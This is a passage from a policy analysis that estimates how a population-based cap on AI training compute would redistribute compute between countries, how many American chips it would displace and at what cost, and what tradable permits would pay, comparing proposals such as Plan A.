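The next table repeats the subtraction for the measures described in the previous section, to check whether the result depends on the way of counting. It also adds four World Bank measures of computing in general. The first is the capacity of the 500 most powerful publicly ranked supercomputers.

| Measure | US share | US gap | China's share | China's gap |
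|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, AI computing power since 2022 | 72% | −67.8 | 10% | +7 |
| Location, number of AI chips | no figure | – | 18% | −1 |
| Known AI clusters, May 2025 | 75% | −70.8 | 15% | +2 |
| AI data centre power, 2024 | 67% | −62.8 | no figure | – |
| Ownership, AI computing power, end of 2025 | at least 74% | −69.8 or worse | just over 5% | +12 |
| Ownership with smuggled chips added | no figure | – | 9% (7–14%) | +8 (+3 to +10) |
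| Ownership, measured in gigawatts | no figure | – | 11.5% | +5.5 |
| Supercomputer capacity | about 50% | −46 | 2% | +15 |
| Secure internet servers | 50% | −46 | 1% | +16 |
| Co-location capacity | nearly 40% | −36 | 7% | +10 |
| Number of co-location data centres | 26% | −22 | 11% | +6 |

The **United States** loses on every measure. Even its smallest share, 26% of co-location data centres, is six times its share of population. It also loses under any credible split of American companies' chips between training and inference. If the world uses 30% of its chips for training, the United States would break even only if it used 1.75% of its own (0.25 million out of 14.4 million), which is far too low to be credible for the country where most of the leading developers are based.

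**China** gains on every measure except number of chips, where it loses a percentage point, but a rule that counts FLOP would not use that measure. The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction, partly because it depends on the unit. Europe 2031 uses the same ownership data to put China's share at about 5% in H100-equivalents and 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

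Counting compute by who uses it adds the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the other half is the 5% of the world's compute that Chinese companies own legally, China's total is about 10% and it would again gain seven points. But at the top of the smuggling range, China would hold 14% before counting rented chips, and its gain could shrink to a point or two.

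China could also lose if it used an unusually large share of its chips for training. The share would have to exceed 51%, which is how much of its chip stock its entitlement would let it use for training. This is possible because China's AI companies have fewer customers abroad, but there is no good evidence for it.

The **European Union** would gain slightly if AI compute were divided by population, but would lose heavily if general computing were. According to the World Bank, Europe and Central Asia have 11% of the world's people, 22% of co-location capacity and about a third of supercomputing capacity, and most of that capacity is in EU countries. Germany alone has 41 of the top 500 supercomputers, or 8%, with about 1% of the world's population. Europe built a lot of computing infrastructure before the AI boom and has bought relatively few AI chips since. A treaty that also covered older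 scientific machines would therefore be noticeably worse for Europe than one limited to AI chips.

For small host countries, the result depends mostly on whether the treaty counts compute by where the chips are or by who uses them. Dror Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's list of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The list omits many smaller models, but it suggests that the chips in Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates do little training for local developers. If the treaty counted training compute as belonging to the developer's country, those three would hold almost none and would become gainers. The EU's gain would rise towards its full 5.4 points for the same reason.

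Counting compute by owner can produce stranger results. Grunewald describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. At the price used for the missing Malaysian servers, that is about 260,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty that assigned compute to the country where its owner is registered would count Singapore as holding 18 times its entitlement because of one company's purchases.

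Poorer countries would gain as surely as the United States would lose. Low- and middle-income countries other than China have 65% of the world's people, but the World Bank finds that they have 17% of co-location data centres, 16% of co-location capacity, 7% of secure servers and 1% of supercomputing capacity. Even on the measure where their share is largest, they would gain 48 percentage points as a group.

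Dividing the compute a few years later would change some of the smaller results. The United States received 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, 何 reported, so its loss is still growing. Europe 2031 forecasts that, measured in gigawatts, the American share will be a little under 70% in 2031, with China at 15%, Europe slightly above 5% and everyone else at 11%. China's population is shrinking while the world's grows. If both continue at this year's rates, China will have about 16% of the world's people by then, and its gain will fall to about one percentage point.

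The building plans that Europe 2031 lists would make less difference to India than their size suggests. India has announced 5 gigawatts of very large projects, but that would be only 1.4% of the total in a world with 370 gigawatts of AI capacity. The Emirates' 5 gigawatts would also be 1.4%, roughly ten times their share of population. South Korea would probably gain from a division by population today, but it has announced 4 gigawatts. If it builds all of that, it will hold at least 1.1% of the world's AI compute with about 0.6% of the people, and would lose compute under the division.

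## How much computing capacity would stand idle

Under the rule, the United States would lose 68 percentage points of the world's training rights. Training uses only 30% of the world's chips in the illustration, so this loss would affect about 20% of the world's chips, or 28% of those in the United States. Most of the affected chips could serve users instead, so owners would probably lose more from falling prices than from idle chips.

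### From lost share to idle chips

Estimating a country's idle capacity takes three subtractions. Start with the chips it uses for training and take away its entitlement. The chips left over are displaced, meaning that the rule forbids their present use. Then take away the displaced chips that permits bought from other countries would cover, and those that their owners could switch to inference:

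idle capacity = training use − entitlement − bought permits − capacity moved to inference

For the United States, with a cap equal to present training, the first subtraction gives

(14.4 million × 0.30) − (6 million × 0.042) = 4.32 million − 0.25 million = 4.07 million H100-equivalents.

Permits could cover some of these chips, at a price that depends on how trading works. Whether the rest stand idle depends on the market for inference. The final step is to estimate the value of the idle chips and the income that the other chips lose. All of this assumes that 30% of compute goes to training.

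### The share of compute that goes to training

Only a few developers' finances show how they divide their compute, and they lump training together with research:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | more than half | less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under a third |

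The OpenAI rows come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI derived the 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports. The latest figures come from Anthropic's IPO filing, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

OpenAI's accounts suggest that research and training may have taken somewhat more than half of its compute in 2025. According to TechSpot, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion that year for research and development, while the total cost of serving customers was $7.5 billion. If the Microsoft payments were all for compute, research and training took about 59% and serving customers 41%. A range of 50–65% for research and training covers most of this evidence.

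These developers use about half of the world's compute or less. By You's estimate, OpenAI alone had 10–15% of working capacity at the end of 2025. The explorer's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if 16 million chips were working then, and 51% if only 12 million were.

Nobody has a good figure for how much of the remaining compute goes to training. Suppose it is between 10% and 30%. The lowest combination of these assumptions puts research and training at 25% of the world's compute, and the highest at 48%:

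0.38 × 0.50 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.25

0.51 × 0.65 + 0.49 × 0.30 = 0.48

The assumed 30% is plausible but towards the low end, and a range of 25–50% is safer. The American figure is probably in the upper part of that range because the leading developers do most of their work in American data centres.

The range also depends on what counts as training. Developers run many experiments before the run that produces a finished model, and Epoch AI finds that final runs accounted for a small share of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined. If final runs take between a tenth and a fifth of R&D compute, they use 2.5–10% of the world's compute. Their share of FLOP would be a little higher, because final runs keep chips busier than experiments do. A treaty that counted only final runs would therefore displace very little compute. Scher and colleagues' broader definition would cover most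 experiments too.

It isn't clear whether training's share of compute is rising or falling. Futurum (2026), a consultancy, puts training at 41% of spending in one segment of the cloud market, down from 74% in 2022, and forecasts 28% by 2030. Anthropic's compute has, if anything, shifted toward training since 2025, even though its sales have grown several-fold. Developers may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

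### Three possible caps

If the cap equals the amount of compute the treaty covers today, the number of displaced American chips is easy to calculate. The American gap of 67.8 points is worth 13.56 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Multiplying that by the covered share of compute gives the chips displaced:

| What the cap covers | Share of compute | Displaced, cap at present level | Displaced, cap at a tenth |
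|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 5% | 0.7 million | 0.7 million |
| All training, low estimate | 25% | 3.4 million | 3.6 million |
| All training, as assumed | 30% | 4.1 million | 4.3 million |
| All training, high estimate | 50% | 6.8 million | 7.2 million |
| Training and inference | 100% | 13.6 million | 14.3 million |

A cap at today's training level would displace 4.1 million American chips from training, under the 30% assumption. Most other countries lack the hardware to take over that training. Countries outside the United States and China would be entitled to train with 4.7 million H100-equivalents but hold only 3.6 million. Even if they gave up inference entirely, they would leave more than a million H100-equivalents of their allowance unused. If no country outside the United States trained more than it does now, the world's training would fall by 68%. The 68 points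 are therefore a much better measure of a possible fall in training than of idle hardware.

**A cap at a tenth of today's level** hardly changes the result for the United States, which would already lose 94% of its training under the larger cap, but it would force China to stop 83% of its training. In the illustration, China trains with about 0.6 million H100-equivalents. It would be entitled to 1.02 million under the larger cap but only 0.1 million under the smaller one. China begins to lose capacity once the cap falls below about 59% of present training, even though its share of the cap is still larger than its share of the chips. Worldwide, the smaller cap displaces at least 5.4 million H100-equivalents.

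**A cap that also covers inference** would leave 13.6 million American chips, 68% of the world's total, with no AI work to do in the United States, so they would have to stop or move. The rest of the world would be entitled to run 19.2 million H100-equivalents and has 5.6 million, a shortfall equal to the American surplus. Owners could try to ship the chips abroad if American export controls allowed it, but the chips need about 14 gigawatts of power, and the buildings and grid connections would stay in the United States.

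### Whether inference could absorb the surplus

Moving 4.1 million chips to inference would raise the world's inference capacity by 29%, from 14 million H100-equivalents to about 18 million. AI capacity has been growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, so a 29% increase normally takes about three months.

For most of 2026, customers wanted more compute than they could get. In April, *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) described heavy users who reached their limits after a few prompts and rearranged their working day around the hours when limits reset. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists an estimate from May that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity in one quarter,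 according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Some of this shortage exists because training takes so many chips, however, and the rule would release them all at once. The effect on prices depends on how much more people buy when inference gets cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If each 1% fall in price raises use by e%, 29% more capacity finds buyers when

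new price ÷ old price = 1.29^(−1/e)

With an elasticity of 1, the price falls by 23%, which would roughly undo the 30% rise in chip rental prices that You reported for early 2026. The price falls by 12% with an elasticity of 2, and by 40% with an elasticity of 0.5. If training takes half of all compute instead of 30%, the surplus is larger, and the price falls by 40% with an elasticity of 1.

Axios notes that total spending on compute keeps rising even as the cost of a given amount falls, which suggests an elasticity above 1. But people may have bought more partly because models were improving. Under the cap, developers would release better models less often, so much of the growth in demand might stop. Some business customers are already cutting back. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on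 Anthropic's models in one month, and an executive who sees companies switching to cheaper models as an existential risk.

Anthropic would find it harder than the market as a whole to use all its capacity. It uses under a third of its compute to serve customers, so moving nearly all its compute to inference would more than triple the capacity it had to sell. Its sales have grown that quickly before, with annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Repeating that growth with models that had stopped improving would be much harder, and Anthropic would probably have to sublet capacity to others.

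Few chips would be switched off even if rental prices fell steeply. Owners have already paid for their chips, so they do better to keep running them as long as the income exceeds the running costs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses a rate of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Nvidia chips, or just over a kilowatt each. With a fifth added for cooling and electricity at an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, powering one H100-equivalent costs about 13 cents an hour. The same documentation gives an effective rental price of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour in 2024. Staff and repairs add to the running costs, but rental prices would still have to fall by roughly nine-tenths before switching chips off made sense. The oldest chips would be switched off first because they do the least computing per unit of electricity.

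Chip owners everywhere would share the loss, including cloud companies in countries that gain training rights, such as India and France. A 23% fall in rents across all 20 million H100-equivalents would cost owners about as much as scrapping 4.5 million of them.

#### Hardware built for training

Chips are not perfectly interchangeable. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* explains that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different chips, networks, power and response times. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in January 2026 that the company trains on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper infrastructure. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the cheaper infrastructure might use the same chips, since the most advanced ones are often the most cost-efficient.

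The network that joins a training site's chips is the part most likely to lose its purpose. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on a cluster of only a few. If the owner of a large site moved it to inference, each copy of a model would no longer need the fast links between buildings that the owner had paid for. Software is another obstacle to reusing a site. Anthropic can move jobs between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system took years of investment to build.

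At least one large training site has found a new user. xAI, now part of SpaceX, leased its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic in May 2026. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts the deal at more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at the neighbouring Colossus 2. But Anthropic could use the chips for training as well as inference, and it was renting during a shortage. The price would have been much lower if every large training site in the country had come up for rent in the same month.

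#### Inference that helps to build models

Developers run some inference for their own work rather than for customers, including the trials in reinforcement learning and the use of finished models to write training data and run experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in one week.

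If the cap counted only the adjustment of weights, developers could keep much of this work going on displaced chips. Fewer chips would need new customers, but the cap would restrain AI development less. An American data centre could even generate training data for a run in a country with spare entitlement. To close that gap, the cap would have to count inference that contributes to a new model, and inspectors would then have to know the purpose of each job as well as what the chips were doing.

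Barnett warns that future developments might blur the line between training and inference. Barnett also says that states that did not trust each other's monitoring could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would end their income from inference too, so a training cap that nobody could verify might cost as much as a cap on all AI computing.

### What the displaced capacity is worth

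The largest American cloud and internet companies expected to make nearly $700 billion of AI-related capital investments in 2026, according to Axios, including leases and power contracts for future capacity. You's estimate of AI investment by all companies is close to $1 trillion a year. Chips make up about three-quarters of the cost of a new site, and buildings and power make up most of the rest, judging by the loans for Anthropic's expansion that Epoch AI describes. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, or $10.6 billion a gigawatt.

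The import prices used earlier for Malaysia imply roughly $20,000 per H100-equivalent for the chips alone. The TPU loan implies up to $34,000 with racks and networking included, at about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. These prices are for new equipment, but capacity has grown so fast that the average chip is only about a year old. Anthropic is leasing the TPUs for five years, and large cloud companies have typically written off servers over five or six. Writing off the cost evenly over five years leaves a year-old chip at 80% of its original price. Market prices suggest almost the same value, because chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which makes a year-old chip worth about 77% of a new one.

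With a discount of 20%, and training at 30% of compute, displaced American capacity is worth this much:

| Cap | Displaced chips | Value of chips and racks | Cost of buildings and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's training level | 4.1 million | $65–110 billion | about $45 billion |
| At a tenth of that level | 4.3 million | $70–115 billion | about $50 billion |
| Covering inference as well | 13.6 million | $215–370 billion | about $150 billion |

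The building costs are probably too low because they count only borrowed money. The first two rows are upper limits because they assume that displaced chips become worthless, when the chips would almost certainly keep some value for running inference. Even so, the chips in the first row equal only five to eight weeks of the big companies' 2026 investment. The third row's assumption is much more realistic, and its chips and buildings together equal six to nine months of investment. With the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold by December 2026, the third row would total about $0.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion, or a little less because newer chips cost less for the same computing power.

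Phasing the rule in over several years would leave far fewer of today's chips idle than imposing it at once. If the total stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the sales trend that Epoch AI reports, today's chips will make up only a sixth of it in two years. After five years, most of them will be due for replacement anyway.

A data centre can outlast several generations of chips. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites that will house Anthropic's TPUs, the first lease runs for ten years, with options to extend it to twenty. Much of a site's value is in its permits and large power connection, which are scarce. Under a training cap, the owner could install newer chips and sell inference. If the cap covered inference too, the owner could ship the chips abroad but would need a different kind of customer for the power.

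### Who would bear the loss

Shareholders of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would bear the largest share of the losses. By You's estimate, investment now takes most of the operating profit of the companies leading the construction. These companies can absorb losses that would ruin a smaller one. Google and Meta can also use displaced chips for their advertising and recommendation systems, though retraining those systems might count towards the cap.

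Developers that rent their chips are more exposed. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time. Anthropic's compute costs reached 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Unless its contracts excuse it when the law changes, Anthropic would owe the same rent for chips it could no longer train on.

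It could escape some of these payments. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or can be ended by one side. Either side can also end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, and ending them would shift the loss to SpaceX's shareholders within months.

The contracts for the $34.5 billion TPU loan already specify who would lose money first. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Senior lenders, who provide $30 billion, are repaid first, and Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of what they are still owed after a default. Junior lenders provide the other $4.5 billion. They have no such guarantee and receive 8.5% interest for the extra risk.

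Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when it owed the full amount, and the chips sold for half of what they cost, about $17.2 billion. The senior lenders would receive all of this, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $12.8 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the chips sold for nothing, Broadcom would pay its $29 billion and the senior lenders would lose the remaining $1 billion. The risk of a low resale price is greater here than in an ordinary bankruptcy because the rule would push many owners to sell similar equipment at once.

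The building loans work in a similar way. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the five sites and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. Lenders there receive 7.75% interest despite Google's support, so they evidently see some risk of loss. Because of the guarantees, Broadcom and Google bear much of the risk of Anthropic's expansion, on top of whatever they would lose in new chip sales.

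Utilities and local governments would lose little under a cap on training alone, because data centres doing inference would still buy electricity and pay property tax. A cap that also covered inference would remove about 14 gigawatts of electricity demand. A utility that had built power lines and substations for the data centres would have to pass the cost on to other customers or its shareholders, unless its contracts guaranteed minimum payments. Local governments would lose tax revenue, and a data centre they had attracted with tax breaks might close before it had paid much tax.

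## Who would pay whom if entitlements could be traded

The previous section assumed that only the country holding an entitlement could use it. If countries could sell the permits they didn't need, American data centres could buy permits from India, Nigeria or Brazil and keep training. The United States would still lose, but most of its loss would be annual payments for permits instead of displaced hardware. Much of that money would go to countries with hardly any AI chips.

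### How a sale would work

Suppose an American developer plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP in Texas, but other developers have already used up the American entitlement for the year. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) said in January that state-of-the-art models were approaching 10^27 FLOP. India is entitled to about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP and trains with far less. Its government sells the developer permits for 10^27 FLOP, about a thirteenth of India's entitlement. The treaty's registry moves the permits from India's account to the American one, while the chips stay in Texas. After the run, inspectors check how much computation it used, and the registry cancels that many permits.

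At the rate of use assumed earlier, an H100 does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. If a permit for one H100-hour costs $1, permits for the Texas run would cost about $690 million, and permits for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would cost $2 million.

India and the developer both do better than they would under a rule without trade. India sells permits it would otherwise have let lapse, and the developer buys them only if the training run is worth more than the permits cost plus what the chips could have earned from inference. American payments over several years might well exceed the $65–110 billion of chips that a ban on trade would displace, but no developer would have to buy permits.

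Trade also removes most of the slowdown. The world's training could stay at the cap instead of falling by as much as 68%. Anyone who supported the rule as a way to slow AI would therefore want a lower cap if the treaty allowed sales.

### The bill at $1 an hour

If every country keeps training in proportion to its holding, the gap from section 3 determines who pays:

payment = gap × total cap × permit price

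In the illustration, the cap is 6 million H100s training all year, or 8,760 hours each. The United States has a gap of −67.8 percentage points, so it pays

0.678 × 6,000,000 × 8,760 × $1 = $35.6 billion a year.

That sum would buy the 4.07 million H100-years by which American training exceeds the American entitlement. It would add only around 5% to what the biggest American technology companies are spending on compute clusters this year. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, puts that spending at about 2% of US GDP.

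The cap allows 6.3 H100-hours a year for each person in the world, so at $1 an hour each person's share is worth $6.33 a year. A country that sells its entitlement can receive at most that much per person, and only if it does no training itself.

| | Permits traded (million H100-years) | Payment a year | Per head | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | buys 4.07 | pays $36 billion | $102 | 0.1% |
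| India | sells 0.77–1.07 | receives $6.7–9.4 billion | $4.60–6.30 | about 0.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | sells 0.90–0.96 | receives $7.9–8.4 billion | $5.90–6.30 | about 0.4% |
| China | sells 0.42 | receives $3.7 billion | $2.60 | 0.02% |

The last column assumes round national incomes of $4 trillion for India, $2 trillion for sub-Saharan Africa and $20 trillion for China. The figures for India and Africa are ranges because little is known about their holdings. China receives less because it already uses more than half of its entitlement. The three sellers together supply a little over half of what the United States buys, and the rest comes from places like Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil.

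These sums are small for the people who would supposedly benefit, but they grow with the stock of chips. For the 50 million H100-equivalents probably sold by December 2026, the American bill would be $89 billion and each person's share about $16. If training took half of all compute instead of 30%, the original bill would rise to $59 billion.

### What sets the price

The assumed price of $1 is probably too high for the cap in the example. A cap equal to present training provides as many permits as developers would want if permits were free, so competition between sellers would push the price towards zero. The European Union's carbon market had this problem in its early years. According to Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, regulators issued too many permits, prices crashed, and critics declared the market a failure before a tighter cap revived it.

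A permit has a price when developers want to train more than the cap allows. If an owner can rent out an H100 for inference at $2 an hour, the middle of the 2024 range given earlier, a developer who wants the chip for training must match the $2 and also pay for a permit. The permit price therefore settles at what an hour of training is worth to the last developer who buys a permit, minus what the chip could earn from inference.

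The payments depend on the cap. Suppose developers have a fixed training budget of $105 billion, enough for six million H100-years at $2 an hour. If the cap allows only half as much training, they pay $4 an hour, $2 to the chip's owner and $2 to the seller of the permit. The table gives the payments for other caps, again assuming that countries cut their training in proportion.

| Cap as a share of the training developers want | Permit price | United States pays | India receives | Sub-Saharan Africa receives | China receives |
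|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | near zero | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Two-thirds | $1 | $24 billion | $4.5–6.2 billion | $5.3–5.6 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Half | $2 | $36 billion | $6.7–9.4 billion | $7.9–8.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| A tenth | $18 | $64 billion | $12–17 billion | $14–15 billion | $6.6 billion |

So the $36 billion bill is more plausible for a cap at half of present training, with permits at $2, than for the looser cap originally assumed. China would still sell permits even under the tightest cap. It would train much less than it does now, but high prices would make everyone else train less too, and its share of the permits would still exceed its share of the chips.

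With a fixed budget, the American bill cannot exceed $71 billion. Developers would probably raise their budgets if they believed they were in a race, and the bill could then exceed that limit. Inference rents would also fall as chips displaced from training moved to inference, which would leave more of the budget for permits.

Growth could change the price faster than any of this. If developers' demand and budgets grew 2.5-fold in a year while the cap stayed fixed, permits would go from nearly free to $3 an hour, and the American bill would reach $107 billion. A finance ministry in a poor country would struggle to plan around such volatile income. Letting countries save permits for later years would help, because few governments would sell a permit for pennies if it might fetch $3 the following year.

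The price would also give developers a reason to use fewer of their chips for training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative developer that cuts the share of its compute spent on research to make models more capable from 64% to 19%, and uses the difference mostly to serve customers. If the developer had a million H100-equivalents and the treaty counted all this research as training, the change would reduce its annual permit bill at $1 an hour from $5.6 billion to $1.7 billion. Larsen and Dean propose to bring about this change through a cap and audited disclosures, without a market in permits.

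### Why sellers might get less

A handful of developers do most of the world's frontier training, while well over a hundred governments would have permits to sell. An unsold permit would be worthless to most of those governments at the end of the year, so they would accept almost any offer. The buyers could wait, or ask the American government to negotiate for all of them. If that lowered the price to 10 cents, the bill in the first example would fall to $3.6 billion and each person's share to 63 cents.

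Sellers could respond by withholding permits to raise the price. If India withheld all its spare permits under the loose cap, world training would have to fall by 13–18%, and on the fixed-budget assumption the price would rise from near zero to 30–43 cents. But India would earn nothing from the permits it withheld, while every other seller would benefit from the higher price. A group of sellers would have to agree on how much each would withhold, which is the usual difficulty with cartels. A single international auction with a minimum price would be simpler. American sanctions would presumably also stop companies from buying permits from Russia, Iran and North Korea, which together have about 3% of the world's people.

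Governments that receive payments may not pass the money on to their citizens. *Equitable Atmosphere Declaration* (Rasmussen, 2025) proposes that countries with above-average emissions per person pay those with below-average emissions, and leaves each country free to distribute the money as it likes. It does so because no international body could easily deal with 8 billion people directly. Direct payments would be even harder to justify at $6.33 a person, because identifying and paying everyone could use up much of the money. Nigeria's $1.5 billion might be better spent on clinics or schools than on 240 million tiny transfers, but the rule would not require the government to spend it that way.

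Many permits would also go to countries that would never have used them. Climate negotiators called such surpluses "hot air" after the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia and Ukraine more emission rights than their shrunken economies needed. Other countries could buy those rights and emit more without any cuts elsewhere. Sub-Saharan Africa's 16% of the training cap would be almost entirely hot air. The cap would still limit the world total, but a buyer of these permits would be wrong to say they "offset" its training, because the seller would not have cut any of its own.

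The sellers' main weakness in bargaining is that they have little to fall back on if talks fail. An oil exporter that rejects an offer can still burn its oil or sell it next year, but a country with permits and no chips has only a legal right that it cannot use. It could threaten to do its own training, but it would first have to buy chips, which American export controls might prevent, or rent them, quite possibly from the companies it was bargaining with. India could make this threat more credibly than Ethiopia because it has some data centres and more on the way. Much of an entitlement's value would therefore depend on the seller's access to hardware, which equal shares of permits would not equalize.

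### Permit schemes proposed for AI

No published scheme appears to combine tradable compute permits with equal shares per person. The published schemes differ most in who receives the permits first, and that recipient can keep the permits' value or decide who gets it.

#### AI 2040's Plan A

*Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the permits to national governments first. In its timeline, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The participating countries later restrict the production of compute and robots to fourfold growth a year, although Rodriguez and Cox give the limit as one doubling. By 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about a hundred times all the chips sold worldwide so far, and 80 million robots. According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction permits for this capacity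 and pay their citizens a dividend from the proceeds.

The plan appears to have no formula, population-based or otherwise, for dividing the caps between countries. In its account of a related dispute, over which training methods to ban, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten, and governments end up banning what most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that countries will hesitate to sign an agreement without procedures for settling such disputes, and that any procedure acceptable to one of the two powers would tend to be unacceptable to the other. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. If governments set national caps through similar bargaining, the caps would probably reflect present compute holdings much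 more than population.

Dividing by population would be a difficult compromise if robots were divided too. China would gain from equal shares of compute per person but lose from equal shares of robots, because its share of the world's industrial robots is far larger than its 17% share of the world's population.

In *Introducing Plan A*, other countries join as observers without a real vote and follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that most of the American government's permit fees go to American adults, who each receive $1 million a year by 2035, while about 4 billion adults elsewhere, excluding China, receive an average of $10,000. *Introducing Plan A* puts the American figure at $1.6 million. According to a commenter on *Job less utopia macroeconomics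 in the age of AGI*, the plan's appendix gives plausibility as the only reason for paying foreigners less.

Even the smaller dividend is over a thousand times the $6.33 in the worked example, mainly because the scenario assumes that AI and robots do most of the world's work by then. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if AI could do every job, the scarce input would be physical capital such as chips and robots, and the share of income going to its owners would rise towards 100%. They conclude that policies which spread this income widely are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently. A tradable entitlement would give people in countries without chips a claim on some of this income. If permits earned a tenth of the world's present income, each person's share would be about $1,400 a year.

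Séb Krier, another critic of the plan, objects that its caps create "state-administered scarcity rents", or income that exists only because governments have made something scarce. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counters that the plan spreads power among more companies and countries than the status quo does. This addresses who would control AI but does not answer his objection about rents. A population rule would create the same kind of rent and give it to more governments.

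#### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's February 2026 scheme has a regulator sell permits to developers, who can then trade them, instead of giving permits to countries. The regulator defines which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute for them. An independent evaluation of the developer's safeguards sets a multiplier for the number of permits a run needs. If the multiplier were 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, permits for the Texas run would cost the careful developer about $560 million and the careless one just over $1 billion.

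In the final step, auction revenue pays for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in poorer countries. Christoph does not set the share they would receive. The multipliers would also make the total cap less exact. If most developers earned a multiplier below 1, they could do more training than the nominal cap, and a treaty that divided the cap among countries would have to decide whose entitlement the extra training counted against.

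#### Free permits for companies

Bornstein and Bedi would give companies free permits that cover only inference. They want companies to use less computation for each answer, partly to reduce emissions and partly so that academics and smaller companies can earn money from being efficient.

Carbon markets commonly hand out free permits in two ways. Grandfathering gives each company a fraction of its past use. Applied to compute, it would give most permits to the American companies that already do most of the computing. Benchmarking would give each company permits for a standard amount of computation per unit of output, so a company that used less would have permits left over. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average chatbot query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If that were the standard, a company that answered 2.5 billion queries a day with a quarter less computation would have permits for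 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP left over each year, worth about $130 million at the price in the worked example.

Governments that run carbon markets tend to give companies free permits because companies that had to buy them might move somewhere with looser rules. This risk would be smaller under a worldwide cap on training compute, as long as every country with many chips took part.

| Scheme | Who receives permits first | What the cap covers | Who gets the money |
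|---|---|---|---|
| Population rule with trade | Governments, by population | Training | Governments with unused entitlements |
| Plan A | Governments, by negotiation | Compute and robots | Citizens, with far more for Americans than for most others |
| Christoph | A regulator, which auctions them to developers | High-stakes training runs | Partly safety work in poorer countries |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Companies, free | Inference | Companies and academics that use less computation |

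### What equal shares of carbon would pay

Rasmussen's carbon payments use the same gap formula as tradable compute entitlements. Each country pays or receives the carbon price times its population times the difference between its emissions per person and the world average.

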